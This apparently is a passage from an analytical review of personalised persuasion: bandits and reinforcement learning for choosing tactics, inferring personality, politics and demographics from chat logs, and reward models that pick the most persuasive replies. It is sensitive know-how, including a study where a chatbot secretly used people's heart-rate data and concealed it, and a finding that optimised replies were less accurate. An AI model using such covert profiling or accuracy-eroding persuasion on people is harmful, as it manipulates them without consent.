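The reminder system's only information about customers was how they had responded to earlier emails. A contextual bandit also uses information available when it chooses a tactic, such as the day of the week or how far the person walked yesterday. In the earlier notation, it learns to predict E[Y(a) | x] for every tactic as it runs, and x can change from day to day.

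Context affects the choice of tactic only if the model lets it change the predicted response to some tactics more than others. The bandit in *Tailored Behavior-Change Messaging for Physical Activity* (Song, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) predicts how a person will rate a message by adding a score for their circumstances, such as their confidence that day, to a score for the type of message. The first score is the same for all four types, so it cancels out when the bandit compares them, and a confident person has the same chance of getting each type as a discouraged one.

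Song and colleagues tested this bandit with 54 people, who rated 941 messages on a five-point scale. Fixed messages chosen by the bandit scored 2.76 on average, and randomly chosen ones scored 2.62. When a language model wrote the message using what the person had said about their day, the average was about 3.8, whether the bandit or the language model had picked the type of message. Choosing the type seems to have mattered much less than the wording, although Song and colleagues note that the language model's messages were also longer.

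Other trials have measured behaviour instead of ratings. Aguilera, Arévalo Avalos and colleagues (2024), in *Effectiveness of a Digital Health Intervention Leveraging Reinforcement Learning*, analysed 168 people with diabetes and symptoms of depression. For 24 weeks, a contextual bandit using Thompson sampling chose which type of text message one group received each day and when. That group's daily steps rose 19%, compared with 1.6% for people who received random messages and 3.9% for a control group.

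This result is less impressive than it looks because the groups started from different levels. In the researchers' model, the adaptive group rose from about 3,200 steps a day to 3,800, while the random group rose from 3,700 to just under 3,760. The groups therefore finished almost level, and some of the adaptive group's gain may have been a return to normal after a low start. The bandit also chose "no message" far less often than the random schedule did, so its group received more messages.

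The largest trial had a more modest result. Lee, Hegde and colleagues (2026), in *A Personalized Exercise Assistant Using Reinforcement Learning*, enrolled 13,463 users of Fitbit activity trackers and analysed 7,711 of them. One group received no nudges (short messages in the Fitbit app encouraging activity), a second received them at random, and a third received them according to a fixed rule based on an initial survey. For the fourth group, a contextual bandit chose each nudge's theme and time of day from 12 combinations. It learned from how each person's steps over the next 24 hours compared with their usual level.

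In the first month, the bandit's group gained 218 more steps a day than the random group (p = 0.005). The starting average was about 5,600. In the second month, which Lee and colleagues had chosen in advance as the main test, the lead was 147 steps and was no longer statistically significant. Random nudges and survey-based nudges did no better than no nudges.

Even the first month's lead does not show that the bandit learned what worked on each individual. No group received the single best nudge every day, so the bandit may have gained its lead partly by finding nudges that worked better for everyone. It sent more evening messages, and more messages about people's ability to be active, than the random schedule did. People's step patterns before the study, their weight and their age influenced its choices most, while their ratings of earlier nudges had little influence.

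*Personalizing a mental health texting intervention using reinforcement learning* (2025) found no overall benefit from learning which type of message to send and when, compared with random messages. A post hoc analysis found a benefit for people with mild depression.

### Planning for how the person will change

A bandit picks whatever seems likely to work best now, but one attempt at persuasion can change how well the next one works. Albers, Neerincx and Brinkman (2022), in *Addressing people's current and future states in a reinforcement learning algorithm*, give the example of Martha, who wants to be more active but has no running shoes. Suggesting a walk will work best this week. Explaining how to buy shoes may achieve little now, but it makes later suggestions to go running more likely to succeed.

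Full reinforcement learning takes this into account. The system records the person's state and learns how much each tactic achieves in that state and which state it tends to leave the person in. It then scores each tactic by adding its immediate reward to the discounted value of what can follow. Albers and colleagues use a discount factor of 0.85. Suppose Martha would put in 5 points of effort this week and 5 next week if the system suggests walks, or 3 this week and 9 next week if it starts with the shoes. Over two weeks, the walks score 5 + 0.85 × 5 = 9.25 and the shoes score 3 + 0.85 × 9 = 10.65, so the system should start with the shoes.

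Albers and colleagues tested the idea on more than 500 daily smokers who were thinking about quitting. In each of five short sessions, a chatbot suggested a small preparatory activity, such as listing reasons to quit. It appealed to authority, consensus or commitment, asked the person to make a specific plan, or used no persuasion. At the next session, people rated the effort they had put into the activity from 0 to 10.

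The chatbot chose tactics at random in the first two sessions. The researchers used 516 of the resulting responses to train four rules of increasing complexity, then randomly assigned each person to one rule for the remaining sessions. The simplest rule used commitment, the tactic with the highest average, on everyone, so this trial includes a best single tactic as a baseline. The other rules took account of the person's state, made up of three yes-or-no features such as whether they thought they could do the activity.

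| What the rule considered | Average effort at the last measurement |
|---|---|
| Best tactic overall | 5.59 |
| Best tactic for the current state | 5.46 |
| Current and likely future states | 5.88 |
| The same, giving more weight to data from similar people | 5.11 |

Planning ahead did best, but its lead of 0.29 over using commitment on everyone is smaller than the standard error of the difference, about 0.35. More complex rules did not do better in general, and the researchers estimated a 39% probability that added complexity increased effort. Results were more encouraging in the later sessions among people who felt involved in the activities, but the researchers identified those people from a questionnaire at the end, when the chatbot could already have affected their answers.

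With five tactics and eight possible states, 516 responses average about 13 per combination, which is few for learning small differences. The rules were based on other people's responses and each person's current state, and did not update as an individual responded. Albers and colleagues suggest adding such updates as a next step.

In the same study, people who felt involved in the activities reported far more effort than those who didn't, by 2.84 points in one session. The choice of activity may therefore matter more than how the system asks people to do it. *Reinforcement learning for proposing smoking cessation activities that build competencies* applies the same kind of learning to that choice.

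### Why a record of responses can mislead

The customers in the reminder trial received about nine emails each, or two or three for each of the four kinds of message. That reveals little about one person. Ben, for example, donates 10% of the time after an endorsement and 30% of the time after a story. To have an 80% chance of detecting that difference with an ordinary statistical test, a charity would have to ask him about 60 times each way. A bandit can benefit from weaker evidence. After five requests of each kind, the story would be ahead about 66% of the time, tied 24% of the time and behind 10% of the time. But most people's responses to two tactics differ less than Ben's, and few charities can ask someone ten times.

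The estimate also assumes that a tactic's success rate stays the same. In the reminder trial, success fell the longer customers had been with the service, and a bandit will most often repeat a tactic that succeeds early. A bandit can allow for this by treating repetition as part of the context. Lauffenburger, Yom-Tov and colleagues (2024) did this in *The impact of using reinforcement learning to personalize communication on medication adherence*, a trial with 60 diabetes patients. Their bandit's inputs included the number of days since it had last used each feature of a message, such as a mention of loved ones. Adherence was 13.6 percentage points higher than in a group that received no such messages, but no group received generic messages, so the trial can't show how much the personalisation contributed. Albers and colleagues note as a related problem that they trained their rules on the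 first two sessions, when the chatbot was still a novelty.

Some customers would have uploaded their data without a reminder. If the system chose tactics at random, these uploads would only add noise, but an adaptive system doesn't spread its tactics evenly over time. If it used authority mostly in a customer's first weeks, when she was keen, and consensus mostly later, authority will have the better record even if the two work equally well on her.

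Finally, a system learns to produce whatever its designers count as success, which is rarely the outcome people want in the end. Kaptein and van Halteren counted uploads, although the service was meant to get people to exercise. Albers and colleagues measured self-reported effort rather than whether people quit smoking, because it can take months or years to know whether someone has quit for good, and by then many other things may have influenced the result. They also warn that a tactic could succeed on the chosen measure while lowering people's confidence in themselves.

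*Causal Predictive Optimization and Generation for Business AI* (Zhao, Jena and colleagues, 2025) describes a LinkedIn sales system that learns which actions to recommend from salespeople's responses rather than customers'. For each customer account, a contextual bandit with Thompson sampling recommends one of three actions to the salesperson: encourage the customer to use the product more, try to prevent a cancellation, or offer an upgrade. The bandit receives a reward of +1 if the salesperson clicks on the recommendation, −1 if they dismiss it and 0 if they do neither. Separate models estimate how much contact from a salesperson would increase each customer's spending.

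Zhao and colleagues report that the system raised bookings, measured against renewal targets, by about 60%. They compared changes in North America, where salespeople had the system, with changes in similar accounts elsewhere. Anything else that affected the two regions differently during those months could have contributed to the increase. They did not run a randomised trial, partly because withholding the system from some salespeople could have cost revenue and made sales quotas unfair. The 60% figure also covers the whole system, including the models that decide which customers to contact, so it does not show how much the bandit added by learning from clicks.

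## How does a system predict for a person it has never tried to persuade?

A new person's persuasion profile contains no data. Kaptein and van Halteren's reminder system started every customer with the same four estimates, so it couldn't distinguish one new customer from another. To do better, a system has to use the responses of similar people. It has to estimate what the new person is like and how people like that respond to each tactic.

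Suppose a charity's chatbot judges from a few messages that Carla is 70% likely to be an extrovert. In the charity's earlier experiments, telling a story instead of citing an expert's endorsement raised donations among extroverts by 1 pp and lowered them among introverts by 5 pp. The best prediction of the story's effect on Carla weights the two figures by their probabilities: 0.7 × 1 − 0.3 × 5 = −0.8 pp. If w is what Carla wrote and t is the trait, the general formula is

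E[effect | w] = Σ P(t | w) · E[effect | t],

summed over the possible values of t. It holds as long as her messages contain no other information about the effect. Carla is probably an extrovert, and extroverts respond better to stories, but the chatbot should still use the endorsement. It would have to be more than 83% sure of her extraversion before the story became the better bet.

### What people's writing gives away

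Before language models, inferring a trait from text usually meant training a separate classifier on thousands of labelled examples, but a general-purpose model can do this with only a prompt. In *LLMs Can Infer Political Alignment from Online Conversations*, Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026) asked GPT-4o whether the writers of online posts leaned Republican or Democratic. Their data came from 3,511 Debate.org users who had stated their party and 1,992 Reddit users who were popular in either a conservative or a Democratic community. The researchers removed the comments from those two communities before testing the model.

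The researchers report F1 scores, which combine the share of a model's Republican labels that are correct with the share of all Republicans it finds. With two equal groups, random guessing scores about 0.5 and a perfect model scores 1. From a single text, GPT-4o scored 0.65 on Debate.org and 0.62 on Reddit, only a little better than the best conventional classifiers (0.61 and 0.58). When they took a majority vote across each user's texts, keeping only those on which GPT-4o was most confident, it scored 0.69 on Debate.org and 0.80 on Reddit without using any text from political categories.

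Some of those subjects are close to politics. Arguments about religion on Debate.org were almost as revealing as arguments about politics (0.74 against 0.75), while sports, music and fashion revealed less. Mentions of Tesla or Taylor Swift made the model more confident. On both Reddit and Debate.org, its least confident predictions were little better than chance, while its most confident ones scored above 0.8. A persuader could therefore tailor tactics only when the model is confident, and use the best single tactic on everyone else.

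These users were probably easier to classify than most people. They had either announced their party or won approval in a partisan forum, and someone with weak political views may leave fewer clues.

A model can also infer a person's demographics from their conversations with a chatbot. Zaman and Garimella (2026), in *Inferential Privacy Leakage in Anonymized Conversational AI Logs*, analysed the complete ChatGPT histories of 1,057 people in Brazil, India, Nigeria and Pakistan. They removed messages in which people described their own demographics, then used an open-weight model, Llama 3.3 70B, to infer those demographics from the remaining messages. It scored 0.86 for country, 0.76 for gender and 0.51 for age bracket. The first 5% of a person's history contained most of the information the model could use to infer country and gender, though 5% of several months of conversation can still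 be a lot of text.

These scores are averages that give larger groups more weight, so they can hide very poor results for smaller ones. The model misclassified half of the women as men and did not correctly classify anyone aged 45 or over. It misclassified about a quarter of the Nigerians and half of the Pakistanis, often as American or British. Zaman and Garimella trace these errors to stereotypes, such as associating technical questions with men and fluent English with Americans. A persuader relying on such a model could choose tactics for a female engineer in Lahore based on the responses of American men. Giving the model more of her technical questions might only reinforce the error.

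A model can occasionally build a detailed profile of a person from one conversation. In the most extreme case in *Measuring Personal Information Exposure in Mental Health-Related Conversations with LLMs* (2026), a model correctly inferred 15 of 21 attributes, including demographic and clinical ones, from a single ordinary exchange. Because it was the most extreme case, it is weak evidence of what a typical conversation reveals.

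### How well models infer personality

Much of the theory about matching tactics to people concerns personality, which seems to be harder to infer than country or party. Cögendez, Zimmermann and Zufferey (2026), in *Can LLMs Infer Conversational Agent Users' Personality Traits from Chat History?*, tested whether LLMs could infer personality from people's real ChatGPT histories. Desmarais (2026), in the Euronews report *AI can predict your personality from chat history, study finds*, says the data covered 668 users in the United States and United Kingdom and more than 62,000 chats, and gives an accuracy of up to 60%. How good 60% is depends on the number of categories, because guessing would be right half the time with two equal groups and a third of the time with three.

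In *Can LLMs Assess Personality?* (Matšenas, Lello and colleagues, 2026), 33 people held 20 short conversations with a chatbot, which asked questions such as whether they would rather be alone or call a friend after an exhausting day. A second model read the transcripts and scored each person on the Big Five traits. Its scores correlated with those from a personality questionnaire at 0.58 for extraversion, 0.46 for openness, 0.44 for neuroticism, 0.42 for conscientiousness and 0.38 for agreeableness. With only 33 people, these figures are very rough. The 95% confidence interval for a correlation of 0.4 runs from about 0.07 to 0.65.

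Other studies report similar figures, so 0.4 is a reasonable working number, though slightly generous. *Large Language Models Can Infer Personality from Free-Form User Interactions* (2024) found an average correlation of 0.44 when a GPT-4 chatbot tried to draw out people's personalities. Matšenas and colleagues review earlier studies that found correlations of 0.29 to 0.33 for Facebook posts and an average of 0.37 for job interviews. The higher figures tend to come from chatbots that asked personal questions, so a persuader may have to spend part of the conversation asking such questions to predict as well. *Can LLMs Infer Personality from Real World Conversations?* (2025) notes that most earlier evaluations relied on synthetic text or on crowd workers' labels, which may not resemble real conversation.

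Neither a model's stated confidence nor a person's own rating reliably shows whether a personality profile is accurate. Matšenas and colleagues cite a study in which ChatGPT-4's stated confidence was a poor guide to its accuracy, unlike GPT-4o's confidence about political party. In their own study, participants rated the chatbot's and the questionnaire's profiles as equally accurate, at about 4 out of 5, even though the two often disagreed.

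### Reading the body instead of the text

Personality stays much the same during a conversation, but a person may become bored, anxious or annoyed. Sensors might detect this when the person's text doesn't show it. *Sensed but Not Told* (Wei, Qu and colleagues, November 2026) reported an experiment in which an AI persuader received people's body signals without their knowledge.

The 24 participants wore a virtual reality headset that measures heart rate and pupil size. Each had four spoken conversations of six to eight minutes with GPT-4 Turbo, which argued against an opinion they had chosen from a list of everyday topics. In two of the conversations, the model received figures on how much the person's heart rate and pupil size had varied since its last message, along with the resting averages for both. It also had instructions to infer the person's state, choose a tone and adapt its reply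 without mentioning the signals. In the other two, it received neither the figures nor these instructions. Participants had one conversation of each kind before learning about the sensing and one of each kind afterwards.

After each conversation, participants rated the chatbot's persuasiveness from 1 to 7. While the sensing was secret, the average rating was 3.75 with sensing and 2.33 without, a difference of 1.42 points (95% confidence interval 0.66 to 2.17). After the researchers disclosed the sensing, the difference was 0.33 points, which could have been due to chance. Disclosure always came halfway through the session, so tiredness or familiarity with the chatbot may have contributed to the change.

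People can rate a chatbot as persuasive without changing their minds. One participant called the chatbot's points "quite valid" but held too strong an opinion to change it. Wei and colleagues therefore also compared people's agreement with each topic before and after the conversation. Across both halves of the experiment, agreement moved 0.57 points further towards the chatbot's side with sensing than without it (0.06 to 1.07), also on a seven-point scale. People moved towards the chatbot in 25 of 47 conversations with sensing and 12 of 46 without. The 0.57-point difference averages secret and disclosed sensing, so it does not measure the effect of secrecy.

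Wei and colleagues stress that the experiment doesn't show that the chatbot read anyone's emotions correctly. The chatbot always received the signals and the instructions to adapt together, so either could explain the result. With sensing on, 68% of its replies contained a question mark, compared with 92% with sensing off. People may simply have found the chatbot more persuasive when it asked fewer questions. A useful further test would give the chatbot the same instructions but another person's heart rate data. If it persuaded people just as well, accurate sensing would not have made it more persuasive.

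Wei and colleagues also had no data on which tone works best on a person in a given state, such as anxiety. GPT-4 Turbo guessed both the person's state and how to respond to it.

### From traits to effects

To estimate how different people respond, the charity has to assign tactics at random and record the relevant traits. Suppose it sends an endorsement or a story to 10,000 people who have taken an extraversion test. Let z be a person's extraversion in standard deviations above or below average, and let S be 1 for the story and 0 for the endorsement. A regression with an interaction between tactic and trait might give

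donation rate (%) = 22 − 2S + 1z + 4Sz.

An average person donates 22% of the time after the endorsement, and the story lowers that by 2 percentage points. Each standard deviation of extraversion adds 1 percentage point to the donation rate whichever message the person gets. It also improves the story's effect by 4 percentage points, which is the interaction.

| Extraversion (z) | After the endorsement | After the story | Effect of the story |
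|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 21% | 15% | −6 pp |
| 0 | 22% | 20% | −2 pp |
| 1 | 23% | 25% | +2 pp |
| 2 | 24% | 30% | +6 pp |

The story works better for people with z above 0.5, about 31% of the population. Its average effect is roughly +1 percentage point across all extroverts and roughly −5 percentage points across all introverts, as in Carla's example.

Estimating interactions takes a lot of data. With 10,000 people, the 4 pp interaction would have a standard error of about 0.8 pp. Wang and colleagues analysed 252 persuadees in the Save the Children conversations. With that many people, the standard error would be about 5 pp, which is larger than the interaction.

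Randomly assigning the tactics also doesn't show that extraversion causes the difference. If the extroverts in the experiment happen to be younger, they may like stories because of their age. This doesn't matter while the charity writes to similar people, but the regression could fail in a retirement community.

A second approach is to build a separate model of the outcome for each tactic. The system fits one model only to the people who received the endorsement (22 + 1z) and the other only to those who received the story (20 + 5z). It then predicts Carla's response under each tactic and subtracts one from the other. With straight lines, as here, the answer is the same as before. The advantage is that each model can be a flexible machine learning algorithm that takes in many traits and finds curves and combinations nobody specified. Shchetkina and Berman name XGBoost, which adds together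 many small decision trees, as a common choice.

The disadvantage is that such algorithms learn to predict donations, but the charity needs the difference between two predictions. If past donors give far more often than other people after either message, an algorithm will learn a great deal about past giving, which barely affects the choice of message, and may ignore the much smaller role of extraversion. Errors in the two predictions can also add up. If one prediction of Carla's donation rate is 2 pp too high and the other is 2 pp too low, the estimated effect is off by 4 pp, the same amount that a one-standard-deviation difference in extraversion would change it.

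Causal forests, which did best in the two flu-vaccination trials, model the effect directly. The statistician Stefan Wager and the economist Susan Athey developed them. They are built from trees, each of which divides people into groups. A tree tests many possible divisions, such as under and over 30, and calculates the effect of the story on each side. It uses the division with the largest difference between the two effects, then divides each group in the same way until the groups are too small to divide further. The tree's estimate for Carla is the difference in donation rates between the people in her final group who got the story and those who got the endorsement.

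A procedure that searches for large differences will find some that are due to chance. Causal forests therefore use one part of the data to choose the groups and another part to measure the effects within them. Even so, a single group is too small to give a reliable estimate. If 26 of 100 people in Carla's group donated after the story and 18 of 100 after the endorsement, the estimated effect is 8 percentage points, with a standard error of almost 6 points. The forest reduces this noise by growing many trees on random samples of the data and combining them.

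Other algorithms search directly for the rule that would have produced the most donations, without estimating effects first. Shchetkina and Berman note that most of these handle only two options and don't extend easily to many, which is a problem for a persuader with ten tactics.

American election campaigns were combining experiments with voter data in this way by the early 2010s. A campaign would contact a random sample of voters, survey both those voters and a group it had not contacted, and model who had changed their minds. It could then give every other voter on its list a "persuasion score", a prediction of how much contact would move them. The scores helped a campaign decide which voters to call, but it would have needed experiments comparing several messages to choose what to say to each one.

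### How the errors compound

The charity's regression used extraversion scores from a test. Carla hasn't taken one, so the chatbot has to infer her score from her messages. Suppose the inferred scores have the same spread as the real ones and a correlation of r with them. If both roughly follow a bell curve, the best guess of someone's real score is r times the inferred one. With r = 0.4, people the chatbot scores at +1 have an average real score of +0.4.

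The predicted effect of the story is therefore −2 + 4rẑ, where ẑ is the inferred score. Across people, this prediction has a variance of 16r², compared with 16 for a prediction from the real scores. The inferred trait therefore explains a share r² of the variation in effects that the real trait would explain, or 16% at a correlation of 0.4. The true share would be lower because the charity also has to estimate the 4 pp interaction from limited data.

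The gain over sending everyone the endorsement falls even faster:

| Correlation with the real trait | Variation in effects kept | People who should get the story | Gain in donation rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 31% | 0.79 pp |
| 0.58 | 34% | 19% | 0.25 pp |
| 0.4 | 16% | 11% | 0.08 pp |
| 0.3 | 9% | 5% | 0.02 pp |

At a correlation of 0.4, the charity keeps about a tenth of the gain, or about one extra donation for every 1,200 people. The story starts with a disadvantage of 2 percentage points, which a weak inference rarely overcomes.

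These figures assume that the charity allows for the errors in the inferred scores. If it put the scores into the original regression as though they were test results, it would send the story to everyone with an inferred score above 0.5, including many people who would be more likely to donate if they got the endorsement. At a correlation of 0.4, the donation rate would be about 0.05 pp lower than if everyone got the endorsement.

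The remedy is to infer scores for the people in the experiment too and run the regression on those. The interaction is then about 1.6 pp instead of 4 pp, and the charity uses the story only for people with inferred scores above 1.25. If the charity switches to a different language model, the correlation may change and it may need to redo the regression.

Even a trait known exactly predicts only part of how a person responds to a tactic, and errors in inferring the trait weaken the prediction further. Personality scores explained only a small part of the variation in Kaptein and Eckles's book experiments. If the real trait explains 10% of the variation in people's responses to a tactic, an inferred trait that has a correlation of 0.4 with the real one explains at most 1.6%.

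The 16% figure can be too low. Questionnaires have errors, so a model's correlation with a questionnaire understates its correlation with the trait. If the questionnaire correlates 0.9 with the real trait, a correlation of 0.4 with the questionnaire could mean about 0.44 with the trait, which would keep 20% of the variation. More importantly, the 16% is right only if the inferred score contains no other information about the effect. Suppose people who write warmly about children get high extraversion scores and also respond well to stories about children. The score would then predict their responses better than we would expect from its accuracy as a measure of extraversion.

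### Why an accurate profile may not help

In the charity's regression, extraversion helps choose a message only because of the 4-percentage-point interaction. A study of how well a model infers extraversion doesn't measure that interaction, which could be zero even if the inference were perfect.

A voter's party is among the most useful facts for predicting how they will vote, but in Coppock and colleagues' experiments it was almost no help in predicting how much an advertisement would move them. Advertisements moved Democrats' candidate ratings only 0.035 points more than Republicans', and even that gap may not be real. Suppose a model identifies voters' parties correctly 80% of the time, roughly what GPT-4o achieved for Reddit users. The gap between the voters it labels Democrats and those it labels Republicans would shrink to 0.021 points, because a fifth of each group would be mislabeled.

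A system doesn't always need an accurate profile either. If a charity has kept what people wrote before it sent them a message, it can estimate the message's effect directly from that text, without scoring anyone's extraversion. This avoids losing information by reducing everything Carla wrote to one imperfect number, and it can pick up clues that no personality test covers. But text varies in far more ways than a test score, so the charity would need many more randomised conversations to tell real patterns from chance.

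## How does a system choose the next tactic during a conversation?

A system may know a person's traits and past responses before a conversation begins. During the conversation, each reply gives the system more evidence about the person, and each tactic it uses changes what it can usefully say next.

Suppose a charity's chatbot is talking to people who hesitate to donate. Half of them distrust charities and half are short of money. Describing the charity's record persuades 30% of the distrustful people and 10% of those short of money, while asking for a very small donation persuades 10% and 30%, respectively. If the chatbot can't tell the two groups apart, either tactic succeeds 20% of the time. If it first asks what is holding the person back, and the answer identifies the right group 80% of the time, choosing the matching tactic succeeds 0.8 × 30% + 0.2 × 10% = 26% of the time. Although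 the question itself persuades nobody, asking it raises the overall success rate unless it makes more than about 23% of people leave.

The system has to estimate how the conversation will end if it uses a given tactic now and chooses well afterwards. In reinforcement learning, this estimate is the Q-value, Q(h, a), where h is the conversation so far and a is the tactic. The system uses the tactic with the highest Q-value. Albers and colleagues' smoking chatbot planned ahead in the same way, but it summed up a person's state in three yes-or-no features. Here the state is everything both sides have said, which makes the estimate much harder. Ten tactics over seven turns give ten million possible sequences, even without counting the person's replies. Only a tiny fraction of these can be tried on real people, so a model has to predict how the others would end.

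Computer scientists were studying how a system should choose its next argument before language models could hold a conversation. Hunter (2015), in *Modelling the Persuadee in Asymmetric Argumentation Dialogues for Persuasion*, describes a system that models the user, updates that model during the dialogue and uses it to pick the next argument. Black and Hunter (2015), in *Reasons and Options for Updating an Opponent Model in Persuasion Dialogues*, analyse a persuader that lists the sets of beliefs the other party might hold. Whenever an argument fails, the persuader crosses out every set with which it would have succeeded. In one of their examples, the list omits the true set, so the persuader crosses out everything and gives up one argument too early. Both papers are purely formal. Rosenfeld and Kraus, in *Providing Arguments in Discussions Based on the Prediction of Human Argumentative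 Behavior*, studied more than 130 human discussions and found that formal argumentation theory was a poor predictor of which arguments people chose. Their own learned model was right 76% of the time, but it predicted which arguments people would use, not which would persuade them.

### Letting a language model choose

The simplest approach today is to describe the tactics to a language model and let it choose. Hackenburg and colleagues tested this in 2025 experiments with 76,977 UK adults, 19 language models and 707 political issues. Each person rated their agreement with a position, explained their view in writing, discussed the issue with a model by text and then rated their agreement again. The conversations lasted two to ten turns and averaged seven turns and nine minutes. The researchers randomly assigned the model and its instructions, and a control group had no persuasive conversation.

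GPT-4o was 2.94 percentage points more persuasive in conversation than in a 200-word message, and GPT-4.5 was 3.60 points more persuasive. This doesn't show that the models adapted well to each person, because a conversation also takes longer and can include more facts.

One of the eight prompts described all the tactics and let the model use any or none of them as the conversation went on. The prompt to use facts was about 2.3 pp more persuasive than a bare instruction to persuade. No other prompt beat the bare instruction by more than 1.37 pp, so free choice was at least 0.9 pp less persuasive than using facts on everyone. In the later petition study, however, a prompt that let the model mix the tactics got more signatures than the prompt to use facts did. Whether a model's own choices beat a fixed tactic seems to depend on what the persuader wants people to do.

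### Scoring replies before sending one

The 2025 experiments also tested a more systematic method, using the reward model to choose from 12 or 20 drafts of each reply the one predicted to change the person's beliefs most. But people rated their agreement only before and after the whole conversation, so nobody measured the effect of each turn on their beliefs. The reward model had to learn from 56,283 conversations how the final result depended on what both sides had said up to a given point. In principle, it can therefore give a high score to a question that has no immediate effect on beliefs but tends to lead to more change by the end.

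These conversations are better training data than conversations between people. In the Save the Children conversations, persuaders differed in skill and enthusiasm, which may have affected both their choice of tactic and their success. A language model's reply depends only on its instructions, the conversation so far and some randomness in word choice. If the reward model receives the instructions and the conversation as input, the remaining differences between replies are close to random, as they would be in an experiment.

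Hackenburg and colleagues then tested the reward model on new participants, who were randomly assigned to a persuader with or without it. The reward model increased the persuasive effect of two open models, Llama 3.1 8B and 405B, by an average of 2.32 pp. The 8B model's effect rose from about 6 pp to 9 pp, making it as persuasive as the August 2024 version of GPT-4o, a much larger commercial model. The gain was much smaller for models that their developers had already trained extensively, such as GPT-4.5 and Grok 3. The weighted average was 0.63 pp, with −0.08 pp in one study (p = 0.864) and 0.80 pp in the next (p < 0.001).

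A little arithmetic shows why the gains might differ. Suppose the true effects of the drafts at a given turn have a standard deviation of s, and the scores have a correlation of r with those effects. If both follow a bell curve, sending the draft with the highest score instead of a random one gains

r · s · m

per turn, where m is how far the best of several random draws typically lies above the average. It is 1.63 standard deviations for 12 drafts and 1.87 for 20. With r = 0.4 and s = 0.5 pp, choosing among 12 drafts gains about 0.33 pp per turn, or 2.3 pp over seven turns if the gains add up. So even a mediocre reward model could produce the gain seen in the open models. Going from 12 drafts to 20 raises the gain by only 15%, but halving s cuts it in half. This fits the explanation that Hackenburg and colleagues suggest for the smaller gains, which is that the commercial models' drafts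 may have been too similar to leave much to choose from.

They also trained the open models to imitate about 9,000 of the most persuasive earlier conversations, which had no clear effect (+0.26 pp, p = 0.230). One possible reason is that some of these conversations changed beliefs more because the people were easier to persuade, so the models learned from replies that were not necessarily more persuasive. The reward model avoids much of this problem because it compares several replies to the same person.

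The experiment doesn't show how well a reward model can choose between tactics. All the drafts in a conversation followed the same prompt, so the reward model could pick a better set of facts but couldn't switch from facts to a story. Hackenburg and colleagues expect choosing across prompts to work better, and they call their result a likely lower bound.

It is also unclear what the reward model was selecting for. The open models made 1.15 more factual claims per conversation when they used it. Across the prompts, each extra claim was associated with about 0.30 pp more persuasion, so the extra claims would explain only about 0.35 pp of the 2.32 pp gain. The share of accurate claims fell by 2.22 pp, even though nobody had trained the reward model to prefer false ones.

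### Inventing the rest of the conversation

The reward model needed tens of thousands of conversations. Researchers at Carnegie Mellon University and KDDI Research, part of a Japanese telecommunications company, tried to get by with the 1,017 Save the Children conversations by generating alternatives to them. Zeng, Legaspi and colleagues (2025), in *Causal Discovery and Counterfactual Reasoning to Optimize Persuasive Dialogue Policies*, describe a process with four steps:

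1. Label every message with a tactic. People had already labelled 300 of the conversations, with 27 labels for persuaders and 23 for persuadees, such as "negative reaction to donation". The researchers trained two copies of GPT-2, an early language model, on these and used them to label the other 717. In tests on the labelled conversations, the accuracy was 92.3%.
2. Search for causal links between the two sides' labels. An algorithm called GRaSP tries many orderings of the labels to find a simple network of causes and effects that fits the data.
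3. Generate exchanges that never took place. The system takes something a persuadee said, picks a persuader tactic linked to it, and finds a message from the existing conversations that uses this tactic and suits the context. A neural network then predicts the persuadee's response, as a list of 768 numbers that represents a message's meaning, not as words.
4. Train a policy on the generated conversations. A separate model predicts the donation at the end of each one, and a reinforcement learning algorithm uses these predictions to learn Q-values.

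In the paper's main example, a persuadee reacts badly to the idea of donating. The real persuader responded with a foot-in-the-door request, asking for something small first, and the persuadee gave $0.05. GRaSP links that kind of reaction to a logical appeal instead. The predicted donation after a logical appeal is $0.10 if the system takes the continuation from existing conversations and $1.00 if it uses the neural network. The tactic is the same, so the difference comes entirely from how the system produced the rest of the conversation.

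For the whole dataset, Zeng and colleagues report predicted donations of $508.78, 6.5% more than the $477.62 people gave. The prediction was $496.15 when they replaced the causal search with a random choice of alternative replies, the method Zeng, Legaspi and colleagues (2024) had used in *Counterfactual Reasoning Using Predicted Latent Personality Dimensions for Optimizing Persuasion Outcome*.

The causal links are less useful for choosing tactics than they sound. *Generative Framework for Personalized Persuasion* (Zeng, Dong and colleagues, 2025) describes a fuller version of the process, in which GRaSP found 36 links, all running from something the persuadee did to something the persuader did next. Half of them lead to logical appeals, for instance after the persuadee asks about the task. Even if every link is real, they describe how persuaders tend to respond, which may not be what persuades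 people. The system uses the links to narrow down which replies it considers, and relies on the donation model to judge which are best.

Zeng and colleagues argue that the donation model is reliable because its predictions for the real conversations closely match the real donations, but this is weak evidence that it can predict donations in conversations that never took place. A policy that looks for the highest prediction will also tend to find replies that the model overrates. Suppose 100 possible replies would all lead to the same donation, and the model's predictions are typically off by 20 cents. The reply with the highest prediction would then appear to raise about 50 cents more than the average one. The reward model can also overrate replies, but this couldn't inflate the gain that Hackenburg and colleagues found, because they measured it on real people.

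The predictions also depend heavily on the method used to generate responses. The fuller version tests two such methods and adds an estimate of the persuadee's personality, updated each turn. On the full dataset, including this estimate raised predicted donations by 54% with one method ($1,958 to $3,009) and by 5% with the other ($2,758 to $2,905). The people and their personalities were the same in both cases, so at least one of these figures reflects the method more than the value of knowing someone's personality.

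The personality estimates look too accurate. From a single exchange, the model explained 83% of the variation in questionnaire scores, equivalent to a correlation of about 0.91. Chatbots that spent a whole conversation asking personal questions reached a correlation of only about 0.4. If the test data included exchanges from people whose other exchanges were in the training data, the model may have learned to recognise individuals. Zeng and colleagues did not run a field experiment, and neither version of the system has been used to persuade anyone.

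### Reading a model's activations

A system that adapts during a conversation needs a way to measure whether its current tactic is working. Jaipersaud, Krueger and Lubana (2025), in *How Do LLMs Persuade?*, tested linear probes for this purpose. When a language model processes text, it computes long lists of numbers called activations. A linear probe multiplies each of these numbers by a weight and adds up the results to predict something about the text. Since the model computes the activations anyway, a probe can run after every turn, or even every word, with almost no extra computation.

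Jaipersaud and colleagues trained probes on activations from Llama 3.2 3B, a small open model. One probe predicted whether the persuadee had been won over, five each predicted whether the persuadee was high or low on one of the Big Five traits, and one predicted whether the persuader was appealing to logic, emotion or credibility. The training data contained only about 100 examples of each category, all from conversations that GPT-4o wrote. They tested the probes on the Save the Children conversations, with some generated examples of failed persuasion added, and on a collection of conversations between language models.

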